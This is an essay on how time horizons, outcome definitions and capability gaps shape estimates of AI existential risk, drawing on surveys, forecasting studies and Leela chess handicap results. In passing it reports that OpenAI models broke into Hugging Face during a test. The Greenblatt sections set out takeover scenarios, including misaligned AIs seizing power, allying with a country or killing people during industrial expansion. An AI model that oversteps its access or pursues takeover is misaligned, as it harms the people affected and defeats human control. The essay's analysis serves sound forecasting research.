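AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran the largest test of whether specifying a time horizon changes risk estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the autumn 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents who had published at six leading AI venues. About 15% of those contacted took part.

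Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version, which AI Impacts added that year, set a time limit.

| What the question asked about | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing the outcome | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
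| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

Adding a 100-year limit lowered the mean estimate by 1.8 points and did not change the median. Taken at face value, the means imply that the researchers placed almost nine-tenths of the all-time risk in the next century.

The answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 23 points, so chance could produce a gap of this size. A rough 95% range for the true effect of the time limit runs from slightly below zero to almost four points. The experiment rules out a large effect on the mean, such as halving it, but leaves open whether there is a small effect or none. The median is not very sensitive here because people like round numbers. If many respondents choose 5%, quite a few can lower their answers before the median moves.

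In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Katja Grace answers criticism of the survey and treats the similarity as a strength. She argues that if the median respondent sees a 5% chance within 100 years, the chance over all time must be at least 5%, so researchers can pool the versions and conclude that the typical respondent sees a risk of 5% or more. Her logic is sound, and it answers critics who thought that only a handful of people had faced a question about extinction. But the answers may be similar because respondents paid little attention to the time limit.

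Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be the more probable of the two. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave a mean estimate 3.2 points higher than those asked the general question. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and it also appeared in 2022, when the means were 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for the general question. Naming a cause raised the answers by more than adding a deadline lowered them.

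### Why a hundred years looked like forever

The respondents may have meant their answers, believing that if AI destroys humanity at all, it will do so this century. Their forecasts of AI progress give this some support. In aggregate, they gave a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist by 2047. If the danger comes with such machines, much of it would fall well within a century.

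But Grace and colleagues also asked other respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event. Their forecast reached a 50% chance in 2116. A hundred years from the survey ends in 2123, so nearly half of the probability falls outside the window. Researchers who expected the catastrophe to follow soon after full automation should have given a hundred-year figure not much more than half their figure for all time, or about 9%. They gave 14.4%. A catastrophe could come before full automation, so they may still have meant what they said, but that explanation fits this forecast poorly even though it works with the other one.

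Some respondents may also have assumed a time horizon of their own, which nobody recorded. Someone asked about "future AI advances" may think of their lifetime or their children's, and few people will think thousands of years ahead. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question would change little for them.

People often judge how likely an event feels and then fail to adjust for the length of the period. In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe work by the psychologist Barbara Mellers on forecasts of whether Bashar al-Assad's government would fall in Syria. Ordinary forecasters put the chance at 40% over three months and 41% over six. Superforecasters said 15% and 24%. At a steady rate of risk, 40% over three months would mean 64% over six, and 15% would mean 28%. The superforecasters' 24% was close to the steady-risk figure, while the ordinary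 forecasters barely adjusted for the longer period.

The AI researchers' answers resemble those of Mellers's ordinary forecasters. Grace and colleagues say that, as far as they know, their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting. They also found that the framing of the question strongly affected the dates. They gave half of the respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. The estimated time until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 34 years among those given fixed years and 17 among those given fixed probabilities.

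Grace and colleagues cite an even larger effect from 2023 research by Karger and others. College graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times smaller when the researchers first showed them the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replies in the FAQ that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed this only once. She adds that if people only needed a reminder of what rare events look like, AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject should give much lower estimates than the rest, but theirs are similar or slightly higher. Her reply is a good reason to doubt that people who say 5% really believe 0.0001%. It doesn't resolve the missing time horizon, since someone can sincerely give the same 5% for a decade, a century or all time.

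In the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence exists, and then to estimate how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans within a certain time. The median estimate was 10% for two years afterwards and 60% for 30 years, so the respondents were clearly able to take a time frame into account.

The layout of the questions may be part of the reason. The two periods received 282 and 281 answers, which suggests that the same people answered both, and anyone who has to give one number for two years and another for 30 will think about the difference. Respondents who saw only one version of the extinction question had nothing to compare it with. Another possible explanation is that two years is short enough to rule out a great deal, while 100 years may not be. A researcher could separate these explanations by asking the same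 people, on a single page, for the risk of extinction within 10, 30 and 100 years and over all time.

### The question spreads without its deadline

AI Impacts published its next round in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the general question drew a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The survey again used three versions of the question, so it could have repeated the experiment, but Portfolio gives only their combined mean, 18.2% from 1,489 respondents. That is close to the general question's mean. The time limit may have had almost no effect, or higher answers to the loss-of-control version may have offset lower answers to the hundred-year version.

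Other researchers have used the version without a deadline for comparison. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted it for an audience. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers. The paper's explanations for the gap include the self-selected audience, two more years of AI progress, and a note in the question about "unimpeded" development. Because the question had no time horizon, the audience may also have been thinking further ahead than the researchers.

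*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of 241 language models with those of the 1,321 researchers whose question included no deadline. If the models learned their numbers from the public debate, they probably also learned to leave out the date, as people in that debate often do.

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania compares two sets of expert estimates. A 2022 chart shows estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100, ranging from 0.1% to 100%. For the December 2024 survey, he gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% but no time period. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The spread within each set supports his conclusion, but some of the disagreement in the survey could come from respondents who had different periods in mind.

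### Agreement over a thousand years

Some of the best evidence on how much the time horizon matters comes from a 2023 study of AI risk whose 22 participants had to state it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, ran the study as an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what would change their minds. A journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

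The institute chose participants who disagreed. The "concerned" group were subject experts, and the "skeptical" group were mainly superforecasters. The median forecast for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the skeptical group. Neither group moved far toward the other during the project.

The institute also asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, a major fall in population and very low self-reported well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%. The concerned group's forecast was therefore only a third higher than the skeptics', compared with more than 160 times as high for the narrower outcome by 2100.

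The institute changed two things between the skeptics' estimates of 0.12% and 30%. It lengthened the period from less than 80 years to 1,000, and it widened the outcome. Some skeptics probably accept the danger and merely expect it later. But a skeptic who thinks that AI might make people miserable and that it will never wipe them out could give both estimates without any view about timing. To know how much of the change came from the horizon, we would need the skeptics' forecast of the narrow outcome over a thousand years, or of the wide outcome by 2100.

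The answers to another question do point to timing. The institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Someone who expects this in 2450 has good reason to put the risk by 2100 very low, whatever they think of the danger afterwards. A participant in an earlier forecasting tournament on existential risks wrote that arguing about a well-defined version of p(doom) was frustrating, but revealed that the main disagreement was over whether AI would be transformative this century.

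These dates also show how an undated claim can obscure the difference between the two groups. The median view in both is that AI will eventually take over from humans as the main force in the world, but only the typical concerned participant expects this by 2100. Such a takeover would not necessarily be a defeat, since people might hand over power willingly and do well out of it.

The collaboration had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so the medians don't represent the views of experts or forecasters in general. It was better suited to testing whether near-term events could settle the dispute, but the result was discouraging. Among the questions that would resolve by 2030, one of the best the participants found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

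### The ten-year estimates of 2026

Dates became much more common in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off the month's debate, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His statement has a deadline but no probability, and "could" fits almost any probability above zero. Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", gave neither a deadline nor a probability (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

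Hubinger gave both a probability and a ten-year horizon, and Tom's Hardware put both in the headline of *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. That week, BBC Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, about the same estimate. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade didn't seem unreasonable. He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

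Hinton was endorsing a number already in circulation, so his answer isn't an independent estimate. It also seems high compared with his 2024 estimate on the list, which is 10–20% with no time horizon. If both numbers are right and cover the same outcome, at least half of the all-time risk falls in the next ten years. He may believe that, or he may have become more worried since 2024. He may also have found 10% a reasonable number for a frightening possibility, whatever the period.

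That last suspicion extends well beyond Hinton, because 10% turns up at nearly every horizon.

| Who gave the estimate | Figure | Outcome | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lex Fridman, podcast host | About 10% | AI kills everyone | Ever, by King's account |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% (median) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None stated |
| Toby Ord | 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years |
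| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI kills everyone | Ten years |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills everyone | Ten years |

Fridman and Hubinger make very different claims, although their numbers look alike on the list. If the risk stayed constant, a 10% chance in a decade would become about 65% over a century. Some of the people listed surely do hold different opinions, and Ord made his estimate six years before Hubinger, when AI systems were much weaker. A reader who sees "10%" repeatedly should be slow to count it as agreement.

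The date had an effect on the public argument. A Bloomberg columnist, in a column that Insider.gr carried in Greek, writes that people who predict disaster from AI had seemed to be losing the debate for most of the previous two years, and presents Hubinger's "within the next decade" as part of their return. But the columnist also describes the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face during a test, and calls from company leaders to slow down. Hubinger gave his date around the same time, so nobody can say how much of the change it caused.

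An extinction estimate with a deadline commits the forecaster to a minimum probability that a capable AI will exist by that date, which an undated estimate does not. AI can't kill everyone by 2036 unless somebody has built an AI capable of it by then. Anyone who gives a 10% chance of AI causing extinction by 2036 must therefore give at least a 10% chance that such a system will exist by then, and normally more, since a system might have the ability and never use it.

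Critics can now dispute the timing. Klainerman calls predictions that AGI will soon kill us all irresponsible, and his reasons mostly concern "soon". He argues that existing systems improve parts of themselves under human direction, which is far from sustaining their own improvement without people, and he expects the major new ideas in AI to come from humans for the foreseeable future. If he is right, a claim about the next 300 years could still be true, but a ten-year estimate would be very hard to defend unless Hubinger thinks AI could kill everyone without that kind of self-improvement.

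Forecasters can also state what they assume about AI progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a survey from May and June 2026 in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to estimate many of the risks under specific scenarios of AI progress. The institute used the answers to estimate part of the extra risk from rapid near-term progress. With this approach, someone who thinks rapid progress is unlikely can still say how dangerous it would be, and readers don't have to guess whether a low estimate reflects doubt about the speed of progress or about its danger.

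Hubinger gave a single estimate, 10% over ten years. If he also gave estimates for five and fifty years, readers could see when he thinks the danger is greatest and whether he took the time period into account when he chose 10%.

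## Defining the outcome and choosing the deadline

In 2023, Paul Christiano published probabilities for several bad outcomes from AI. He gave a 22% chance that AI systems take over the world. He also gave a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of somebody building powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labor obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within those ten years. If someone had asked only for his p(doom), he could have answered with any of these numbers.

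The outcomes overlap. Of the 20% chance that most people die, 11 percentage points come from AI takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars in a period of rapid change. The 46% is the sum of the 22% for takeover, those 9 points, and another 15 for other irreversible mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia. Christiano warned readers not to take the exact numbers seriously, since he might say 33% one day and 66% another. But that is a twofold difference, while the 46% is about four times the 11% for mass death by takeover, so his answer depends more on which outcome is chosen than on which day he is asked.

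### What might count as defeat

Extinction is the easiest outcome to define. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define it as no member of *Homo sapiens* being alive. A disaster that killed billions but left survivors wouldn't qualify. If the survivors couldn't have children, extinction would occur only when the last of them died. In an earlier tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute counted a population below 5,000 as extinction, a threshold that could leave survivors to record the outcome.

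Sienicki and Sienicki also describe an irreversible collapse, in which people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all real influence over the future and any way to regain it. People could be numerous and rich and still be disempowered. Disempowerment might also happen without a disaster, if people handed over one decision after another, each time for good reasons, until they could no longer take any back.

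Forecasters should distinguish between two kinds of disempowerment. One is takeover, in which AI systems gain power that people didn't mean to give them. The other is displacement, in which AI becomes the main force in the world, perhaps with everyone's consent.

| Outcome | Are people still alive? | Who runs the world? | Could anyone confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | AI or nobody | No |
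| Unrecoverable collapse | Some | AI, people or nobody | Only after a very long wait |
| Takeover without extinction | Yes, perhaps billions | AI, against people's wishes | Yes, given a clear test of control |
| Displacement | Yes, perhaps everyone | AI, perhaps by consent | Yes, given a clear test of influence |

### A collapse that lasts a million years

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who ran the institute's adversarial collaboration, defined an "existential catastrophe" as either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant annual world output below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars, about 1% of that year's actual output, or a population below 1 million. Either condition had to begin before 2100 and last continuously for at least a million years.

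Nobody could confirm such a collapse until about the year 1,002,000, but people could rule it out much sooner. The collapse must begin before 2100 and continue without interruption, so output and population above the thresholds in 2100 would show that it had not happened. Therefore, only forecasters who expected no collapse could ever get credit for being right.

The million-year period is meant to define "unrecoverable." Sienicki and Sienicki point out that no description of the world at one moment can show that a loss is permanent, because the same loss might be temporary in one case and permanent in another. Failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove permanence either. A forecaster who wants an answer has to replace permanence with something observable, such as a population below 1 million for 20 consecutive years. This is a different question, since civilization might still recover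 in year 21, but people could answer it within a lifetime. Forecasters can estimate the chance of a later recovery separately, but nobody will be able to score that estimate.

According to Josh Rosenberg, who posted on the EA Forum as Jhrosenberg, the institute first wanted to stay close to Toby Ord's definition, which includes unrecoverable dystopias and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. After several interviews with experts, the team still had no satisfactory way to resolve those parts. Its advisers on the concerned side thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the danger.

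### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI. In a typical takeover, he expects the economy to grow enormously and the AIs to keep some people alive. He gave five scenarios, including these three:

- AIs kill hundreds of millions or billions of people while seizing power, then leave the survivors perhaps a billionth of all resources, which would still support a huge population.
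- AIs gain control of an AI company, ally themselves with a powerful country and gradually acquire influence, without ever having a reason to kill large numbers of people.
- AIs obtain legal rights, compete peacefully in the economy and eventually hold most of the world's power and resources.

Output and population would stay above the institute's thresholds in all three scenarios, so none would count as an existential catastrophe. Greenblatt conceded that people might disagree about how bad the two peaceful scenarios are, since everyone now alive could live a full and comfortable life. He still counts them because humanity would lose control of its long-run future.

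Rosenberg replied that the institute had also asked for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% among the concerned participants and 1% among the skeptics, compared with 20% and 0.12% for existential catastrophe. He correctly concluded that a very large gap remained under the milder definition, although it shrank from more than 160-fold to 32-fold. His reply doesn't answer Greenblatt's main objection, because hardly anyone dies in some of Greenblatt's scenarios.

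The 60% question also helps explain why the skeptics gave 30% for a wide range of harms over the next thousand years. Their median rose only to 1% when the outcome was less extreme but the deadline was still 2100. Most of the remaining increase must come from the longer period, or from harms other than mass death, such as widespread misery.

Greenblatt also objected to the displacement question. The institute had counted AI as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future" only once its power over people at least matched the power people held over other species in 2023. He asked whether this included cases where people follow AI advisers that truly serve them, slowly turn themselves into AIs, or choose trustworthy AIs as their successors. Rosenberg agreed that the wording was highly imperfect. He said it included people who chose to defer to AI advisers but was ambiguous about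 people who merged with AI.

Greenblatt suggested asking instead when AIs will surpass people by as much as people surpass field mice, or when civilization will harness more than 1% of the sun's yearly energy output. Rosenberg found these questions useful but said they didn't address takeover. Either milestone could in principle be reached with people still in charge.

### From takeover to extinction

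Whether a takeover forecast is close to an extinction forecast is disputed. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half the people then alive will die, and the chance of extinction is about 25%. He argues that AIs with no concern for people would kill everyone as a side effect of industrial expansion, but that sparing people would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a very weak wish to keep people alive might be enough. Of the 25 percentage points, he attributes about 15 to industrial expansion, 4 to AIs that actively want people dead, and most of the rest to killing during the takeover itself.

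One reader accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. Someone who thinks a takeover is 20% likely should then put the chance of extinction at 5% on Greenblatt's view and about 17% on the reader's, even though the forecast of whether AI wins is the same in both cases.

### The two-strangers test

A good way to check a definition is to imagine two strangers separately applying it to complete records of what happened. If they could reach different answers, the definition needs better wording.

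The instructions for writing questions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) require the writer to define every key term and ensure that both answers are possible and that a source will be able to settle the question on the closing date. For example, "Will Putin and Zelensky meet before 2026?" needs a definition of "meet", because people could disagree about whether a video call counts. The writer may not know in advance which source will settle a question about whether the current Dalai Lama will die before 2026, but his death would almost certainly be reported.

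Greenblatt proposed defining takeover by whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. This captures the danger well, but strangers judging the forecast would have to infer what the AIs could have done from records of what they did. He later added that the AIs must be unintended successors, or successors so misaligned that the people who appointed them would regret it. He called it unfortunate that the wording had to be so complex.

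Even his own definitions seem to conflict on whether AIs peacefully acquiring most of the world's power counts as a takeover. In his exchange with Rosenberg, he called it one. The *Notes*, however, exclude power that AIs gain by trading with people, provided the AIs mostly keep their side of the deals. Two strangers using different definitions could therefore give opposite answers about the same outcome.

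A question about public acts would come closer to passing. It might define a takeover as AI systems controlling the armed forces of countries with more than half of the world's population for 12 months in a row, against the published orders of those countries' governments. The strangers could check what the governments ordered and whether the armed forces obeyed. A gradual takeover in which no government ever gave such an order wouldn't count, so a forecaster who fears that outcome would need another question.

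Strangers can also disagree about causes. If an AI system gives a false warning and a nuclear war follows, one might blame AI for the deaths and the other might blame the generals. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. Some forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, while others saw the remaining dangers as largely separate. They could all agree on how to resolve the any-cause question, because demographers can count the deaths.

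### Calendar dates and event-relative deadlines

A calendar date such as 2100 is the simplest deadline, since nobody can dispute when it has passed. But a single probability then covers both how soon a dangerous AI will exist and how dangerous it will be.

Suppose two people both accept Christiano's 46% probability of an irreversible mistake within ten years of powerful AI being built. One is 90% sure that somebody will build powerful AI by 2050, and the other is 20% sure. The first should then give a 41% chance, and the second a 9% chance, that powerful AI is built by 2050 and an irreversible mistake follows within ten years, which means by 2060 at the latest. The gap makes them look like an alarmist and a skeptic, but it comes entirely from their disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive.

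Christiano avoided this with an *event-relative deadline*, which counts from an event rather than from today. The two people in the example would both say 46% and could see that they agreed. But his 22% for takeover had no stated period, while his 11% for mass death by takeover covered ten years. Dividing the 11% by the 22% to find how often a takeover kills most people could therefore give the wrong answer. When a reader asked, Christiano said he expected almost all of the takeover risk to fall within ten years of powerful AI and hadn't drawn the distinction.

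Estimates from different people are even harder to combine. Forecasters can't multiply Christiano's 22% for takeover by Greenblatt's 25% for extinction after takeover to get a 5.5% risk of extinction, because the two men define takeover differently and Greenblatt counts extinction within 300 years of the takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against directly combining estimates that rest on different conditions, periods or outcomes.

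An event-relative deadline also needs a starting event that people can agree has happened. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note how much the expected date of advanced AI depends on the definition. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median dates for machines that outperform people at every task and for full automation of labor were 69 years apart. A ten-year period starting on the first date would end 59 years before the second date.

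Christiano's "powerful enough to make human labor obsolete" could refer to what AI can do or to how it is used. One person might start the clock when a laboratory has a system that could do everyone's work, and another might wait until employers use it. A named benchmark would be more precise, but Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release, and that test questions leak into training data. An AI could therefore pass the benchmark without being able to replace human workers.

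They also suggest signs that should make governments rethink their plans, and these could serve as starting events. One is an AI system that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. Another is the automation of more than half of AI research. The companies doing the research could measure that best, and outsiders would have much weaker evidence, so the question would need to specify whose figures count.

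The choice of starting event also determines which disagreement the forecast removes. In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics' median chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. The groups nearly agreed on whether this AI would exist by then, but they differed by four centuries on when AI would displace humans. Rosenberg and colleagues list the skeptics' long gap between the two events as a question for further research. Starting the deadline when that kind of AI arrives would leave most of the dispute unresolved. Starting it when AI is far beyond people in every relevant domain would separate the question of how long such a system will take to arrive from the question of how dangerous it would be.

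A conditional forecast still needs a calendar date so that it doesn't stay open indefinitely if the starting event never happens. A forecaster might give a probability of takeover within ten years of the starting event, provided that the event occurs by the end of 2045. If it doesn't, the forecast is void.

### Converting between horizons

To compare a ten-year estimate with a hundred-year one, a forecaster needs a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that an event happens if it hasn't happened yet. If the rate is constant and the probability over *t* years is *p*, then

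probability over *T* years = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*T*/*t*).

If AI has a constant 10% chance of winning in each decade, humanity has a 90% chance of getting through each one. Multiplying 0.9 by itself ten times gives 0.35, so the risk over a century is 65%. It isn't ten times 10%, because AI can win in a later decade only if it hasn't already won. From 2026 to 2100 is 7.4 decades, which gives a risk of 54%. Conversely, a 10% risk over a century is only about 1% per decade.

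But we may have no reason to expect a constant rate. If the danger lies mainly in a short transition that ends with people either losing control or securing it, the risk stops growing after that. Each case in the table starts at a 10% risk for the first decade.

| How the danger changes | First 10 years | By 2100 | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays constant | 10% | 54% | 65% |
| It halves every decade | 10% | 19% | 19% |
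| It ends after the first decade | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Christiano's view is close to the last case, except that his decade begins when somebody builds powerful AI. For someone who shares his view but doesn't know when that will happen, the risk of takeover by a given calendar date rises as the date moves later but never goes much above 22%. With a constant hazard rate, the risk would eventually approach 100%.

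Forecasts for several dates can show how experts expect a risk to change over time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median forecasts for a catastrophe caused by AI were 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. Taking each date as the end of the year, these imply a hazard rate of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about 0.1% a year afterwards. If progress is slow, the medians were 0.08%, 1% and 2%, which imply a rate near 0.02% a year until 2030, about 0.05% between 2030 and 2050, and 0.02% after that. In both scenarios, the implied annual risk changes over time and continues until 2100, though each median may come from a different person, so no single expert necessarily holds these views.

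### Giving several dates

Forecasters can give probabilities for 2030, 2036, 2050 and 2100 instead of a single probability, which makes some mistakes obvious. The probability that AI has won by 2100 can't be lower than the probability that it has won by 2050, and extinction by any date can't be more likely than "extinction or collapse" by that date.

Other answers are consistent but surprising. By one viewer's account, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said on *Doom Debates* that his p(doom) was about 12% and that he put extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. That leaves at most about three percentage points for extinction after 2050 and disasters that people survive. The viewer, who put p(doom) at 60% and extinction by 2050 at 10%, thought this was far too little. Buterin may have good reasons, but someone who heard only the 12% would not have known to ask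 for them.

A forecaster can also check her estimates for different deadlines against what she believes about AI progress. Suppose she gives a 10% chance that AI wins by 2036 and the same chance that it wins by 2100, but expects the first AI capable of winning to arrive in the 2050s. The two estimates are mathematically consistent, but they imply no risk from 2037 to 2100, even though she expects the danger to begin in the 2050s. She should lower the estimate for 2036, raise the one for 2100, or explain why that AI would be harmless.

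## Stating the capability gap

An AI "capable of winning" has to be able to beat particular opponents at particular tasks, but the phrase "smarter than humanity" specifies neither. One reader may picture a machine that outperforms any single expert, and another a machine that outperforms every government, company and army at once, even when they have their own AI systems. A forecaster who uses superiority as a condition has to state the *capability gap*, which is how far the AI side outperforms its opponents at the tasks that decide the contest. Chess players have measured such gaps for decades.

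### What a rating gap predicts

Players' strength in chess has a number, the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only differences between ratings matter. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, then

stronger player's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A gap of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76. A gap of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. The result gets closer and closer to 1 but never reaches it, so "the engine always wins" is not something the formula can predict.

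An expected score also differs from a chance of winning, because it counts a draw as half a win. A player with an expected score of 0.75 might win three games in four and lose the fourth, or win half and draw the rest. The difference would matter in a conflict with AI, because a draw that leaves people in charge is not a defeat.

Very large gaps are hard to measure in ordinary games. At a gap of 800 rating points, the weaker player should score about one point in 100 games, and at 1,200 about one in 1,000. Someone who has lost 100 games in a row can't tell which gap it is. Chess players have an old solution, the handicap, in which the stronger player starts without a piece. In the 19th century, before numerical ratings, they graded amateurs by the handicap they needed against a master, so someone who needed a rook might be called a "rook player".

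### Starting without a rook

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess program with versions that play handicap games on the website Lichess. The table gives Leela's points first. Most of the results come from three of the project's own reports: *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The Nakamura scores are from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the programs.

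| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time for each player | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | David Navara, March 2024 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 3–7 |
| A knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 3.5–4.5 |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | 14–2 |
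| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, 2025 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5–14.5 |
| A rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2166, November 2025 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
| A queen, in return for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |

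Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, and both played Leela in mostly fast games with an extra knight. Navara won easily, but Liang lost badly after Leela's developers had switched to a neural network trained specially for handicap play. So even "a superhuman chess engine" is too vague to predict the result.

A larger handicap helped Nakamura, though less than he had expected. He took 12.5% of the points with an extra knight and 32% with an extra rook, and drew a match of even faster games with an extra queen. Small details, such as who moves first, also matter. Kaufman (2025) reports in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that in queen-odds blitz, humans needed a rating 160 points higher for an even score when Leela moved first.

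Time made the largest difference. With a rook missing, Leela scored 75% against some of the world's best players in blitz. In the slow games in Jerusalem, Leela scored 71% against players whose ratings were about 550 points lower. By Elo's formula, a human would have needed a rating of 2909 to score 50% in blitz and 2321 in the slow games, a difference of almost 600 points. The true effect may be smaller, since Leela's result against the titled players in Jerusalem corresponds to a rating of 2417. Leela moved at blitz speed there too, so only the humans used the extra time.

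*Update on playing with piece odds* explains that the clock matters so much because extra time helps the weaker side, which is ahead in material, more than it helps the stronger side. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* concludes that for anyone who can beat Leela in a long handicap game, there must be a "fair time control" at which the two would be evenly matched.

The Leela Chess Zero project estimates from the Jerusalem results that, in slow games, a human would need a rating of about 2400 to play Leela evenly at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds. Putting these ratings and the blitz rating of 2909 into Elo's formula gives Leela's expected score in matches nobody has played.

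| Opponent's rating | Knight missing, slow game | Rook missing, slow game | Rook missing, blitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 (strong club player) | 97% | 91% | Over 99% |
| 2400 (international master) | 76% | 50% | 95% |
| 2800 (among the best in the world) | 24% | 9% | 65% |

The claim that "the engine always wins" is nearly true in the top right corner of the table and badly wrong in the bottom row. The figures are rough. In Jerusalem, for example, Leela scored 75% against untitled players and 68% against titled ones, a smaller drop than the formula predicts. But anyone who disagrees with a number in the table can test it by arranging a match.

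The way Leela wins gives some support to the view that AI will overcome a bad start. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in handicap games, finding the best move matters much less than creating tension and keeping it. Leela avoids exchanging pieces, complicates the position and waits for mistakes. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another chess program, and some people lost with 92%.

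However, holding a draw is much easier than winning. In the discussion below Kaufman's report, an amateur named Pablo Ignacio Restrepo described drawing five and losing nine of 14 blitz games at rook odds. In the three draws he posted, he blocked the position with pawns and then mostly moved one piece back and forth. The longest lasted 125 moves. People might need far less skill to keep AI from taking over than to defeat it, if the world has anything like a position that stays blocked.

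### Whom the AI has to beat

Leela can play a grandmaster without one of its knights, but it still loses matches on equal terms to Stockfish, the program in Yudkowsky and Soares's imagined game. Blass (2026) reports in *TCEC S29 Superfinal* that Leela lost the final of the main computer chess championship in six successive seasons, scoring between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100. Those scores imply a gap of 14 to 60 Elo points. Leela is far ahead of a grandmaster but slightly behind Stockfish, so a capability gap means little until the forecaster names the opponent.

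Most comparisons of AI with people use unaided humans, who are the easiest opponents to arrange. They are probably also the least realistic, because anyone defending against a dangerous AI would have help from other AI systems.

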